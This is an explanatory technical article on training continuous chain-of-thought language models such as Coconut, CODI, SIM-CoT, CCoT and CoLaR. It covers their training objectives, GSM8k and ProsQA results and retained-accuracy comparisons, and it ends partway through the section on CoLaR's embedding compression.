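# Training continuous chain-of-thought models, and how they perform on long reasoning traces

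## What a continuous chain of thought is and how it is scored

In a continuous chain of thought (continuous CoT), a large language model works through a problem in vectors (lists of numbers) before it answers in text. The model produces a short sequence of these vectors, called latents, and reads each one back as input for the next. In explicit chain of thought (explicit CoT), the standard practice since 2022, the model writes out its working in text and then gives the answer. Latent reasoning is the broader term for any method that does intermediate reasoning in vectors. Researchers at Meta and UC San Diego introduced continuous CoT in December 2024 with a system named Coconut, and most work on it since then has used small models and short arithmetic and logic problems.

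### How a language model produces text

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the small 2019 model used in much of the early research, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest GPT-2 and 24 in the next size up. Each layer computes a new vector for every position in the text, drawing on the vectors at earlier positions. The top layer's vector at the last position is called the final hidden state. The model uses it to calculate a probability for every token in the vocabulary, then picks one as the next token.

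A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers. After each pass, the model appends the token it has picked to the text and runs again, until it produces a token that marks the end. This process, called autoregressive generation, makes written reasoning slow because a solution of 350 tokens takes 350 forward passes, and each pass has to wait for the previous one to finish. A key-value cache reduces the computation in each pass, but not the number of passes. It stores what the layers computed for earlier positions, so a new pass has to process only the newest one.

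Nearly all continuous-CoT models begin as ordinary language models, which researchers then fine-tune, meaning they train the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. These examples are problems with answers and, usually, worked solutions, called traces. Fine-tuning on written traces is fast because the correct text already exists, so the model can receive the correct previous tokens at every position instead of its own guesses (teacher forcing), and a single forward pass covers the whole trace. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the outputs or internal vectors of a teacher model. In this field, the teacher typically reasons in text, while the student learns to reason without it.

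### The change that defines the method

In ordinary generation, a model uses its final hidden state only to pick a token. The next forward pass receives that token's embedding, which is the same whether the model gave the token a probability of 95% or 30%. Coconut, the method in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024), skips picking a token and uses the final hidden state as the next input. The hidden state can take the embedding's place because both vectors have the same length (768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2) and a normalization step after the last layer keeps the numbers from growing too large.

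Yerram, He and Choi (2026), in *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*, write the procedure as a recurrence, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

z_k = H(E(Q), z_1, …, z_{k−1})

Q is the question, as a sequence of tokens, and E(Q) is the sequence of their embeddings. H(...) is the final hidden state at the last position after one forward pass of the model over everything in the brackets, and z_k is the k-th latent. The first latent is z_1 = H(E(Q)). The model appends z_1 to the sequence and runs again to get z_2 = H(E(Q), z_1), and repeats this until it has K latents. It then switches back to text and generates the answer token by token, with the question and all K latents as its context.

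K, the latent budget, is often six on grade-school arithmetic. Hao and colleagues also trained a classifier to decide when the latents should stop. It worked about as well as using a constant number of latents, so they kept the constant for simplicity.

Several later methods place an extra operation between the hidden state and the next input. *Reasoning Beyond Language*, a survey by Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), describes models that send the hidden state through a small projection network to bring it closer to the kind of vector the bottom layer normally receives. Yerram and colleagues' C-MTP differs more from Coconut. The model uses the hidden state to predict two to four tokens at once, and the average of their embeddings becomes the next latent. The recurrence still describes these methods if H includes the extra operation, but it does not describe recurrent depth, a separate branch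 of latent reasoning in which a model runs some of its layers several times within a single token.

### What researchers hope to gain

Continuous CoT may speed up reasoning if it uses fewer latents than a written trace uses tokens. Each latent takes roughly as much computation as a token, one forward pass. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Latent Space* that most tokens in a written trace serve grammar and continuity and add little to the reasoning itself. On an Nvidia A100 processor, Hao and colleagues measured 0.26 seconds per grade-school problem for GPT-2 with explicit CoT, 0.09 seconds for Coconut and 0.03 seconds for a model that answered immediately. Coconut was thus about three times as fast as explicit CoT, on traces of about 25 tokens. Replacing a 350-token trace with ten latents would cut the sequential steps by a factor of 35, so the potential speedup is greatest for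 long traces.

The other hope is that a single step can carry more information. A choice among 50,000 tokens conveys less than 16 bits. A vector of several hundred numbers has space for far more, including several candidate next steps that the model has not yet decided between, and theorists have shown that this can help on certain search problems. However, picking a token does not erase everything else the model computed, since later positions can still draw on the intermediate vectors in the key-value cache. The extra space in a vector is also useful only if training teaches the model to fill it with something relevant. Luke Zettlemoyer, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, made a similar point in Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language*, saying that a continuous space opens up many possibilities "that aren't actually going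 to be helpful".

### From pause tokens to Coconut

Chen and colleagues trace the idea to two earlier lines of work. In one, researchers gave the model more computation before it had to answer. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) noted that a model choosing its next token can use only as many vectors per layer as there are tokens so far. They appended copies of a meaningless "pause" token to the question and ignored the model's output until the last one. A model with one billion parameters gained 18 points on a reading-comprehension test when both its original training and its fine-tuning included pauses. On GSM8k, a standard set of grade-school word problems, its accuracy rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%, and adding pauses only during fine-tuning made it worse.

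The other line of work tried to move the written reasoning inside the model. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) trained a teacher model to reason in text and recorded its hidden states. They trained a second network to predict some of those states from the question alone, and a student model to answer using the predicted states. GPT-2 Medium's accuracy at multiplying two five-digit numbers rose from 2% to 96%. On GSM8k, the same model reached 22%, compared with 17% when it answered directly and 44% with explicit CoT. The smallest GPT-2, which has half as many layers, reached only 10% on the five-digit task, which suggests that a network's depth limits how many steps it can do internally.

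Six months later, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) introduced a simpler method, stepwise internalization, in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*. They started with a model that already reasoned in text and kept fine-tuning it while deleting its trace from the front, a few tokens at a time, until it had to answer with no trace. The smallest GPT-2 trained this way multiplied nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy. Word problems were harder, and the results depended heavily on the model. On GSM8k, Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 38% to 51%, compared with 68% for explicit CoT. Phi-3, about half that size, rose only from 28% to 31%, compared with 74% for explicit CoT.

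Coconut gives the model additional positions to compute in, as pause tokens do, and gradually replaces the written trace with them, on a schedule that Hao and colleagues adapted from stepwise internalization. Every pause token enters the bottom layer as the same vector, but each latent enters as the final hidden state of the previous forward pass, so six latents give the model six successive passes through the network. On GSM8k, GPT-2 reached 34.1% with Coconut, compared with 42.9% with explicit CoT, 16.4% with pause tokens and 16.5% with none of these.

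It is less clear how much of this the latents contributed, because stepwise internalization, which uses none, had already reached 30.0% on the same test. On ProsQA, a logic puzzle that Hao and colleagues designed to reward search, Coconut scored 97.0%, far above explicit CoT's 77.5%, but stepwise internalization scored 98.2%.

### One problem in three kinds of trace

The result of a continuous-CoT experiment depends a good deal on the training traces. Yerram and colleagues illustrate the range of traces with one problem. Bella buys 18 packs of 12 chocolates and gives away 6 packs. How many dozens does she have left?

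| Style of trace | The solution, shortened and paraphrased | Usual length |
|---|---|---|
| Structured | 18 × 12 = 216; 216 − 6 × 12 = 144; 144 / 12 = 12 | about 25 tokens |
| Semi-natural | Bella starts with 18 packs of 12, which is 216 chocolates. After she gives away 6 packs she has 144. That makes 12 dozen. | about 60 to 70 tokens |
| Realistic | An opening line announces a step-by-step solution. Four numbered steps follow, and each restates the facts it needs before it calculates: 216 chocolates at the start, 72 in the six packs, 144 left, 12 dozen. A last sentence repeats the answer in a box. | about 350 tokens or more |

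The arithmetic is almost the same in all three traces, and most of the added length is wording. A semi-natural trace still has one sentence for each equation, so it is easy to tell where each step begins and ends. A realistic trace is a model's unedited output. The one for this problem comes from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model.

In the experiments, however, the realistic traces come from harder problems than the short ones do, so comparing the three styles means comparing across differences in difficulty as well as length.

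A pack of 12 is a dozen, so the answer is 18 − 6, but none of the three traces takes this shortcut. A model can therefore get the problem right without any of the intermediate numbers in its trace, and a correct answer alone is weak evidence that its latents hold them.

### The datasets

Seven datasets recur in this research. The first three supply training traces, and the next three serve only as tests.

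- **GSM8k-Aug:** some 380,000 word problems that GPT-4 wrote in imitation of GSM8k for Deng and colleagues, with structured traces; 100 templates of equations account for 53% of them.
- **GSM8k-Aug-NL:** a version of the same set that keeps the explanations in natural language, and so supplies the semi-natural traces.
- **MATH:** competition mathematics, much harder than GSM8k. For realistic traces, Yerram and colleagues had each model solve the training problems itself and kept the solutions that ended in the right answer.
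- **GSM-Hard:** GSM8k problems with much larger numbers.
- **SVAMP:** short elementary problems whose wording varies in ways that catch out a model relying on surface patterns.
- **MultiArith:** easy problems that need more than one arithmetic operation.
- **ProsQA:** logic puzzles in invented words, for training and testing alike. A list of statements such as "every terpus is a brimpus" forms a network of about 23 nodes, and the model must find which of two concepts a named individual connects to.

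Researchers normally test models trained on either version of GSM8k-Aug on the 1,319 problems in the original GSM8k test set. They then use GSM-Hard, SVAMP and MultiArith to check whether the skill carries over to other problem sets.

### Accuracy, steps and retained accuracy

The basic score is accuracy, the share of test problems for which the final answer is exactly right. The intermediate reasoning earns no credit because it consists of vectors, which nobody can grade. The GSM8k test has 1,319 problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points from the choice of problems alone. A one-point lead is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

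The second figure is the number of reasoning steps, which counts tokens for a model that reasons in text and latents for a model that reasons in latents. Hao and colleagues include the answer tokens, which gives 8.2 for Coconut with six latents, while Yerram and colleagues exclude them and would report 6 for the same run. The count is a fair guide to delay, although a step that predicts several tokens at once takes slightly more computation than an ordinary step.

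Raw accuracies are hard to compare across models and datasets. Retained accuracy is more useful. It is a method's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the same model on the same test after ordinary fine-tuning on the same written traces (CoT-SFT). For example, Yerram and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on structured traces. CoT-SFT scored 61.94% on the GSM8k test, while CODI, a 2025 method that trains latents by distillation, scored 53.03% with six latents, which is a retained accuracy of about 86%.

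53.03 / 61.94 = 0.856

CODI retained about 86% of CoT-SFT's accuracy while using 6 steps instead of 27. This ratio should be reported with both accuracies, because it can rise even when the method's own accuracy falls. On semi-natural traces, for example, CODI's accuracy fell to 47.82%, but its retained accuracy rose to 89% because CoT-SFT's accuracy fell by more, to 53.68%.

### The two baselines

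CoT-SFT is the baseline at the top of the scale. It uses the same model, traces and test as the latent run. If CoT-SFT does well and the latents do badly, the cause is therefore the change from text to latents or the way the researchers trained the latents, rather than a weak model, bad traces or a hard test. A comparison with a larger model, or with scores from another paper's traces, cannot support that conclusion.

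The lower baseline is the same model answering without reasoning, after fine-tuning on only questions and answers. Comparing against it avoids crediting the latents with answers the model would have found anyway. In the GPT-2 experiments of Hao and colleagues, the model scored 16.5% on GSM8k without reasoning and 42.9% with explicit CoT, so its retained accuracy without reasoning was 38%. Latents that did nothing would score the same. Coconut scored 34.1%, a retained accuracy of 79%, but it gained only 17.6 points over the lower baseline, two thirds of the 26.4 points gained by explicit CoT.

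The no-reasoning baseline matters more for larger models, because they can solve more problems without writing out steps. With Llama 3-8B, Hao and colleagues obtained 43.6% on GSM8k from Coconut and 42.2% from direct answers, a difference within the noise of the test. The baseline also matters on ProsQA, where GPT-2 scored 76.7% with no reasoning and 77.5% with explicit CoT. Written reasoning hardly helped, so a method's score as a fraction of the CoT score is not very informative.

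Yerram and colleagues, whose experiments cover the widest range of trace lengths, compare their latent methods with CoT-SFT but give no scores for a model that answers directly. Their results show how much accuracy a model loses when latents replace text, but not how much of CODI's 53% the model would have reached without latents.

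## Training by indirect supervision: Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT

A written trace supplies the correct token for every position, but nothing in the training data shows what a latent should contain. One workaround, which Yerram and colleagues call indirect supervision, is to let the model generate its own latents and use the trace only to judge whether they helped. The main methods of this kind differ in where the training signal comes from. Coconut takes it from the text that comes after the latents. CODI takes it from the activations of a teacher that has processed the trace, and SIM-CoT adds a second network trained to write out each reasoning step from its latent.

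In each case the training signal reaches the latents through backpropagation, which calculates how much every number inside a network contributed to the loss (the measure of error that training reduces). Picking a token would interrupt this calculation. A latent passes from output to input without that step, so an error in the final answer can change how the model produces its first latent, several passes earlier.

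### Coconut removes the trace in stages

Coconut begins with ordinary fine-tuning on full written traces, which Hao and colleagues call the initial stage. At stage k, they delete the first k steps of every trace and put k × c latents in their place, where c is the number of latents per deleted step. The loss covers the steps that remain and the answer, but not the question or the latents:

L_k = −log P(y_{k+1}, …, y_N, a | Q, z_1, …, z_{kc})

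Here y_1 to y_N are the steps of the written trace, a is the answer, Q is the question and P is the probability that the model gives to the correct text. For arithmetic, Hao and colleagues set c to 2. The problem about Bella's chocolates has three steps, so it goes through training like this:

| Stage | What follows the question | What the loss covers | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 × 12 = 216; 216 − 6 × 12 = 144; 144 / 12 = 12; answer 12 | all three steps and the answer | 1 |
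| 1 | two latents; 216 − 6 × 12 = 144; 144 / 12 = 12; answer 12 | the last two steps and the answer | 3 |
| 2 | four latents; 144 / 12 = 12; answer 12 | the last step and the answer | 5 |
| 3 | six latents; answer 12 | the answer | 7 |

A further stage keeps the six latents and deletes any remaining reasoning text. This changes nothing in the Bella example, but a five-step problem loses its last two steps at once. The first stage lasts six epochs (passes through the training set) and each later stage lasts three, except the final one, which continues until epoch 50. Hao and colleagues also reset the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, at every change of stage because it keeps running averages from the previous stage. Two tokens mark where the latents begin and end.

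At stage 1 the model has to predict "216 − 6 × 12 = 144" although 216 no longer appears in the text. It can carry the number in its two latents or work it out again from the question while it writes, and the loss is the same either way. Hao and colleagues point out that the objective rewards latents only for helping to predict the text that follows, not for compressing the deleted text. They consider this an advantage, since the model may find a better representation than the human one. But it also lets a model store almost nothing in its latents whenever it can reach the answer another way.

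Coconut's original results used GPT-2, which was already five years old, and now matter mainly as the starting point for later work. ProntoQA contains true-or-false questions about invented categories, with up to six steps of deduction. On ProntoQA and ProsQA, Hao and colleagues used one latent per step and six training stages. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the number of generated tokens and latents in brackets for the two main methods.

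| Training of GPT-2 | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit CoT | 42.9 (25.0) | 98.8 (92.5) | 77.5 (49.4) |
| No reasoning | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 (8.2) | 99.8 (9.0) | 97.0 (14.2) |
| Same stages, pause tokens in place of latents | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Same stages, nothing in place of the deleted steps | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Latents from the start, no stages | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |

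Trained without the stages, the model did slightly worse on GSM8k than one that answered directly, and about as well as random guessing on ProntoQA. Question-and-answer pairs alone evidently do not teach GPT-2 to store helpful information in its latents.

The two rows above that one show how well the training stages work without latents. On ProsQA, a model that went through the same stages with pause tokens scored 96.6%, compared with 97.0% with latents. Nearly all of Coconut's lead over explicit CoT on these puzzles therefore comes from gradually removing the text. On GSM8k, however, latents add ten points over pause tokens on the same schedule.

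The best-known claim about Coconut is that its latents explore several paths at once. Hao and colleagues stopped the model after one or two latents on ProsQA, made it continue in text, and measured the probabilities of the next concept. In one puzzle, "lempus" was the most likely next concept after the first latent, with a probability of only 0.33. After the second, "rorpus", which lies on a different branch, had a probability of 0.87. They compare this to a breadth-first search, which advances along all branches together before settling on one. The probabilities show that the model had not yet settled on a path after one latent. But a model with identical pause tokens solved almost as many puzzles, so solving them does not require feeding back the hidden state. Hao and colleagues suggest that computing capacity may not be the bottleneck on these tasks.

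On GSM8k, accuracy rose as c went from 0 to 1 to 2. At c = 3 (nine latents), accuracy dropped slightly and varied more between runs, and the loss jumped when training moved to the final stage. Larger models gained less. With one latent per step, Llama 3.2-3B scored 31.7%, up from 26.0% without reasoning, and the 8B model gained even less. Hao and colleagues suspect that extensive training on text makes the switch to latents harder, though they also trained these models for only one epoch per stage after the first.

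### CODI trains a teacher and a student in one model

*CODI* (Shen, Yan et al., 2025) attributes Coconut's deficit on arithmetic to its training in stages. It argues that a model that forgets something at one stage, or doesn't fully learn it, carries the error into every later stage, and that the model sees the complete task only at the end. CODI instead uses a single stage, training one set of weights on two tasks at once from the first update.

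The teacher task is ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model reads the question and learns to write the trace and the answer. In the student task, the same model reads the question, generates six latents and then gives the answer. A small two-layer network with a normalization step processes each hidden state before it goes back in as the next input. Both tasks end with the words "The answer is:" followed by the number, and the link between them is at the colon. The total loss has three terms:

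L = α L_teacher + β L_student + γ L_KD

L_teacher is the usual loss on the trace and the answer. L_student is −log P(a | Q, z_1, …, z_6), averaged over the tokens of the answer. The third term is the distillation loss:

L_KD = (1/M) Σ_l | sg[h_teacher^l] − h_student^l |

M is the number of layers, and h^l is the vector that layer l produces at the colon. The bars stand for the L1 distance between the two vectors, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. The stop-gradient symbol, sg, means that the teacher's vector is treated as a constant, so this loss moves the student towards the teacher and not the reverse. Because the size of these vectors varies greatly between layers, Shen and colleagues divide each difference by the standard deviation of the teacher's activations in the current batch. They set α and β to 1, and γ to 1 for GPT-2 and 20 for Llama-3.2-1B, whose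 distillation loss was much smaller.

In Bella's problem, the teacher reaches the colon after reading the question and the written steps, and is about to produce 12. The student reaches the same colon after the question and six latents. The distillation loss pulls the student's activations at the colon towards the teacher's in every layer. The latents have no targets of their own, so training changes them only through their effect on the activations at the colon and on the answer after it.

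Shen and colleagues give two reasons for choosing this position. The colon is the last token before the answer, and earlier research had found that activations there hold far more information than the model's output reveals. They also offer a derivation, in which the trace adds a shift to the activation that the colon would have had without it:

h_CoT ≈ h_no-CoT + shift(R)

R is the written trace. If this holds, the student only needs to produce the same shift from its latents. However, the derivation leaves out the softmax, which makes the attention weights at a position add up to one. With the softmax, a trace also draws weight away from the question, so its effect is not a simple addition. The derivation is therefore better read as a motivation for the method than as a proof. Shen and colleagues concede that the colon may not be the best choice. For example, some answers begin with a minus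 sign, and accuracy improves when they remove those cases.

They also delete the last step of every trace before the teacher sees it. Otherwise the teacher could copy 12 from "144 / 12 = 12" straight to the answer, and its activation at the colon would hold a copied number and little else. Without that step, the teacher has to do the final division itself at the colon. The effect of this and other choices on GPT-2's GSM8k accuracy was as follows:

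| Version of CODI | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 43.7 |
| Separate teacher trained alongside; student also learns to write traces | 42.7 |
| No small network between hidden state and next input | 42.5 |
| Separate teacher trained beforehand; student also learns to write traces | 42.2 |
| Last step of the trace kept | 31.7 |
| Separate teacher trained beforehand; student learns latents only | 27.1 |
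| No distillation loss | 24.5 |
| No reasoning at all | 19.1 |

The first four scores come from single runs on 1,319 problems and are within 1.5 points of one another, so they do not establish Shen and colleagues' claim that sharing weights raises accuracy. The remaining differences are too large to be due to chance, so CODI does depend on the distillation loss, on deleting the last step, and on training the student to reason in writing as well.

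CODI scored 43.7% on GPT-2, against 44.1% for CoT-SFT. On Llama-3.2-1B it scored 55.6%, against 61.6% for CoT-SFT and 30.9% with no reasoning. CODI kept 98% of written reasoning's gain over the no-reasoning baseline on the smaller model and 80% on the larger one. In the version published in November 2025, Shen and colleagues claim to match explicit CoT only at the GPT-2 scale.

Results followed the same pattern on SVAMP, GSM-Hard and MultiArith, where CODI scored slightly higher than CoT-SFT with GPT-2 but 3 to 6 points lower with Llama. Shen and colleagues attribute the GPT-2 result to less memorization by CODI, which solved 81.5% of its training problems, compared with 99.1% for CoT-SFT.

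Semi-natural traces lowered the scores of both methods. On GPT-2, CODI fell to 35.3% and CoT-SFT to 34.8%. On Llama, CODI fell to 49.7% and CoT-SFT to 54.1%. CODI still used six latents for traces more than twice as long, so its time per problem on GPT-2 stayed at 0.062 seconds, while CoT-SFT's rose from 0.17 to 0.36 seconds.

Some of the information in the latents is readable. Shen and colleagues checked whether the five vocabulary tokens closest to each latent included intermediate results from the written solution. Among correctly answered problems, the match rate was 97% for those with one intermediate result and 75% for those with three. When they trained GPT-2 to write out only such intermediate results before answering, it scored 34.0%, well below CODI, so they conclude that the latents contain more than the intermediate results.

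The evidence for their account of Coconut is less direct. GPT-2 trained with stepwise internalization, which also removes the trace bit by bit, scored 30.1% on structured traces but only 3.2% on semi-natural ones. That fits the idea that gradual removal breaks down when there is more text to remove, but the experiments didn't measure what the model forgot between stages. The stages are also not the only difference between CODI and Coconut, since CODI adds a teacher signal and keeps training the model on written reasoning throughout.

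Shen and colleagues note that all of the student's training signal in CODI arrives at the end of the sequence, a weakness that matters for longer problems. The first of six latents receives its correction from at least six steps away, and this distance grows as latents are added.

### SIM-CoT gives every latent a step to reproduce

In *SIM-CoT* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Wei, Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 with Coconut and increased the number of latents, using two for each reasoning step. Accuracy on GSM8k generally rose as the number of latents increased from two to eight. At ten, training became unstable, and accuracy fell as low as 12.5%, worse than with no reasoning.

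They compared a failed model with a normal one that had the same ten latents. Their main measure is the average distance between two latents for the same problem:

D = 2 / (K(K − 1)) × Σ_{i<j} ‖z_i − z_j‖

D was 28.34 in the normal model and 4.21 in the failed one, so the failed model was producing almost the same vector ten times. Its latents had also moved away from the region where token embeddings lie, with a distance from the average embedding of 39.39, compared with 28.34 in the normal model. Wei and colleagues then looked up the tokens closest to each latent. In the normal model, these were a mixture of numbers and operators such as plus and minus. In the failed model, they were almost all numbers, so the latents no longer indicated whether to add or subtract.

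A model with ten latents can fail, though the normal model shows that it does not always. This agrees with Hao and colleagues, whose runs were unstable at nine latents, and with Shen and colleagues, who found that the accuracy of both CODI and Coconut peaked at six. All three groups saw this on GSM8k-Aug, where most problems take two to four steps. The distances alone do not show whether similar latents cause the drop in accuracy or only accompany it.

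Wei and colleagues blame the lack of any signal that tells one latent from another. Coconut's final stage rewards only the answer, and CODI rewards a good state at the colon, and neither determines which latent should hold which step. SIM-CoT therefore adds a decoder, a second language model with the same architecture as the first. During training, the decoder receives latent k and has to write out step k of the trace:

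L_step = −Σ_k Σ_t log P_dec(y_{k,t} | z_k, y_{k,1}, …, y_{k,t−1})

Here y_{k,t} is token t of step k, and P_dec is the probability that the decoder assigns to it. The total loss is a weighted sum of L_step and the ordinary loss on the answer. The gradient of L_step passes back through the decoder to the latent, and from there to the model that produced it.

For Bella's problem, the decoder has to generate "18 × 12 = 216" from the first latent representation and "216 − 6 × 12 = 144" from the second. It receives neither the question nor the other latents, so each vector has to encode the numbers and operators for its step. Two identical vectors could not produce two different steps, so the loss directly discourages the collapse. Adding the decoder to the ten-latent setting raised D to 32.81, higher than in the normal model.

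Because the decoder is separate, SIM-CoT can be added to Coconut or to CODI. Wei and colleagues ran both themselves, which is why their baselines differ a little from the published ones:

| Model | CoT-SFT | Method | Without decoder | With decoder | Retained accuracy with decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42.7 | Coconut | 36.6 | 44.8 | 105% |
| GPT-2 | 42.7 | CODI | 42.0 | 42.6 | 100% |
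| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.4 | Coconut | 33.2 | 42.2 | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.4 | CODI | 52.7 | 56.1 | 96% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.5 | CODI | 60.8 | 62.3 | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.7 | CODI | 61.1 | 64.1 | 89% |

The decoder raised Coconut's accuracy by 8 to 9 points, far more than chance could explain. CODI gained 0.6 to 3.4 points, and the smaller gains are within the test's noise. CODI probably had less to gain because it already receives a rich signal from its teacher. On the two largest models, SIM-CoT still scores 8 to 9 points below CoT-SFT on GSM8k, although Wei and colleagues describe the gap on the 8B model as closing. Their claim has better support on SVAMP, where the 8B model scored 79.4% with SIM-CoT and 73.1% with CoT-SFT.

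The GPT-2 results are also evidence against the idea that forgetting between stages held Coconut back. With the decoder, Coconut was still trained in stages but overtook CODI and CoT-SFT, so at that size the lack of a training signal for each latent looks like the bigger problem. On the 1B model, Coconut with the decoder remained ten points behind CODI without it, and forgetting is still a plausible explanation there. Wei and colleagues accept that explanation for larger models, and used only CODI as the base for the 3B and 8B runs.

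SIM-CoT removes the decoder at inference, so the model generates its latents and answers as Coconut or CODI would, with the same number of steps and the same delay. On GPT-2, SIM-CoT with Coconut was 2.3 times as fast as CoT-SFT. Training takes more compute because it has to run a second model of the same size. Researchers can also keep the decoder to turn each latent into text and inspect the reasoning. In one example, it wrote out four correct steps of a problem about a watermelon harvest.

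SIM-CoT's added stability may depend on the model. Yerram and colleagues omitted its scores for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from their comparison because training was too unstable. The method also needs traces that divide cleanly into steps, and realistic traces may not.

### Choosing the budget, schedule, checkpoint and teacher

For structured arithmetic, six latents is a reasonable starting budget. Shen and colleagues found that performance peaked at six, which they attribute to the length of the problems. Fewer latents leave too little room for the steps, and more make the sequence harder to optimize without improving results. A larger budget makes more sense with a decoder. Wei and colleagues tested up to sixteen latents on GPT-2 and found that SIM-CoT was more stable than Coconut and outperformed it throughout. The trainer has to fix the number of latents in advance, so easy problems get as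 many as hard ones. In SIM-CoT, any latents left after the model reaches the answer repeat it.

The schedule matters most for Coconut. Hao and colleagues expect that adding latents one at a time and deleting less text at each change would prevent the jumps in the loss. Wei and colleagues replaced one step every three epochs and then trained for another 15. CODI has no stages to plan, but its settings vary with model size. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was 0.003 for GPT-2, 0.0008 for Llama 1B and 0.0001 for Llama 8B. The number of epochs fell from 40 to 10 to 6. Wei and colleagues chose low values for the largest models because those models were more prone to instability and overfitting.

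The experiments suggest starting from a model that can already reason in text about the same kind of problem, or teaching it to do so during the run. A Coconut model learns this in its initial stage, and a CODI model learns it through the teacher task. Yerram and colleagues started all their latent methods from a model they had already fine-tuned on written traces. The weakest results in both sets of GPT-2 experiments include models that had to learn latents without this training in written reasoning. Coconut without stages scored 14.4%, and a CODI student that never practised written reasoning scored 27.1%.

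CODI's teacher can be the model itself, so only one set of weights has to be in memory. With GPT-2, a separate teacher worked about as well, provided that the student also learned to write traces. The teacher cannot simply be a larger and better model, because the distillation loss compares teacher and student layer by layer, so both need the same number of layers and vectors of the same length. SIM-CoT's decoder can be larger than the model it helps train, but this reduced accuracy. For Llama 1B, a 1B decoder raised CODI's accuracy from 52.7% to 56.1%, while a 3B decoder lowered it to 50.4% and an 8B decoder to 50.0%. Wei and colleagues suggest that the larger decoders represent text differently, which makes the latents harder for them to decode.

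### Latents have to be generated in order

All three methods still have to generate latents one after another during training, as they do at inference, because each latent depends on the ones before it. Teacher forcing cannot avoid this, because there are no correct latents to substitute for the model's own. Training with n latents therefore requires n + 1 sequential forward passes, followed by backpropagation through all of them. On Hao and colleagues' arithmetic schedule, 38 of the 50 epochs use the full six latents, which requires seven passes per example.

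A key-value cache keeps the computation well below seven times that of a single pass. Yerram and colleagues report an overhead of about a factor of two for CODI with six latents compared with C-MTP, which trains in one pass. The passes must still run one after another because each latent depends on the one before it, so much of the processor's capacity goes unused. This delay grows with the number of latents, and a longer trace is likely to need more of them. Training in a single pass would require a target for each latent that the trainer can compute from the trace before the model produces any output.

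## Training by direct supervision: CCoT, CoLaR and C-MTP

Direct supervision computes a target for each latent from the written trace. Usually the trainer cuts the trace into groups of consecutive tokens and merges each group into one vector. The vectors replace the tokens in the training sequence, and the model learns to predict each vector from the question and the vectors before it. Because these target vectors all exist before the model produces anything, teacher forcing works as it does for text, and a single forward pass trains every position.

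Coconut, by contrast, trains each latent on the model's own earlier outputs, so it departs further from teacher forcing with every latent, as *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) describes. Direct supervision avoids this during training. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) also uses direct supervision, but in a design that adds reasoning states to successive chunks of a text. The target states come from written annotations, so one parallel pass can process all the chunks.

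At inference, the model still has to generate its latents one at a time. It also conditions on its own earlier predictions, some of them wrong, although it was given only correct latents in training. Ordinary fine-tuning on written traces creates the same mismatch, but the model can get more wrong at each step when a latent stands for several tokens.

The three main methods differ in how they build the target and in what the model has to predict:

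| Method | Target for each latent | What the model learns to output |
|---|---|---|
| CCoT (December 2024) | a hidden state selected from a pass over the full trace | the hidden state itself |
| CoLaR (May 2025) | the scaled sum of the embeddings of one to five tokens | a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the vector |
| C-MTP (July 2026) | the average of the embeddings of two to four tokens | a probability distribution for each of the tokens |

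### CCoT copies selected hidden states

*Compressed Chain of Thought* (Cheng and Van Durme, 2024) introduced CCoT in the same month that Coconut appeared. Cheng and Van Durme ran a model over the full written trace and chose a fraction of its hidden states as targets. They then trained the model to produce those states in order, fitting one layer after another with a squared error scaled by the variance of the targets. Each hidden state depends on all the text before it, so the chosen states can carry information from tokens whose own states were not chosen. A separate module produces the answer, and a classifier determines when to stop generating latents.

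On GSM8k, Llama-2-7B-chat scored 8.9% with no reasoning and 31.5% with the full trace. CCoT scored 15.1% with one latent for every twenty tokens and 17.9% with one for every ten, so the longer version achieved about 40% of the gain from written reasoning. Adding latents stopped helping at about one for every five tokens, which Cheng and Van Durme attribute to approximation errors. This is plausible, since each extra latent is another imperfect copy that later ones build on.

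### CoLaR merges embeddings

CoLaR (Compressed Latent Reasoning) uses simpler targets. In *Think Silently, Think Fast*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) build them from token embeddings, which they can look up without running the model. At each training step, they draw a compression factor s at random from 1 to 5, so a 60-token trace might become 60 latents in one step and 12 in another. At inference, the user sets the speed by stating a factor in the prompt.

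At every test factor except 5, this random training on all five factors gave higher scores than training on a single factor. A model trained on factors 1, 3, 5 and 7 could also work at 2, 4 and 6. But CoLaR did not work well with fractional factors such as 1.5, or with factors above the largest one in training.

To merge a group of s tokens with embeddings e_1 to e_s, CoLaR adds them up and divides by the square root of s:

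z = (e_1 + … + e_s) / √s

Dividing the sum of the embeddings by the square root of their number preserves their variance. Suppose that the entries of an embedding have a mean of zero and a variance of v, and that different tokens' embeddings are uncorrelated. The sum of s embeddings then has variance s × v. Dividing the sum by √s returns the variance to v, whereas averaging divides by s and reduces the variance to v / s. An average of five embeddings would therefore have only a fifth of the variance of the model's usual inputs. Tan and colleagues found that the embeddings of most pretrained models do have a mean close to zero. If they didn't, dividing by √s would shift the mean.

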